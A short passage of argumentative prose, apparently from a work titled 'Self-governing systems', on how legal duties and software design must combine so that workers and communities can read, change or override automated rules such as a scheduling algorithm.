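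People who already control their own system need less help from the law. The residents of an eco-village could agree to buy software with a manual switch, test new rules in a simulation and appoint an outside auditor. An employer could voluntarily install the same software, and many workers would benefit, but the employer could also remove the switch when energy prices rose. *Self-governing systems* addresses this problem by calling for enforceable guardrails against people who accumulate power, abuse it or refuse to give it up.

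Legal duties wouldn't achieve much either without suitable designs. A court could order an employer to give its drivers a vote on the scheduling rule, but the vote would change nothing if nobody could read or replace the rule in the supplier's software. Before the employer buys the software, the law would have to require that people can change the rule, because adding that ability afterwards may mean replacing the whole system.
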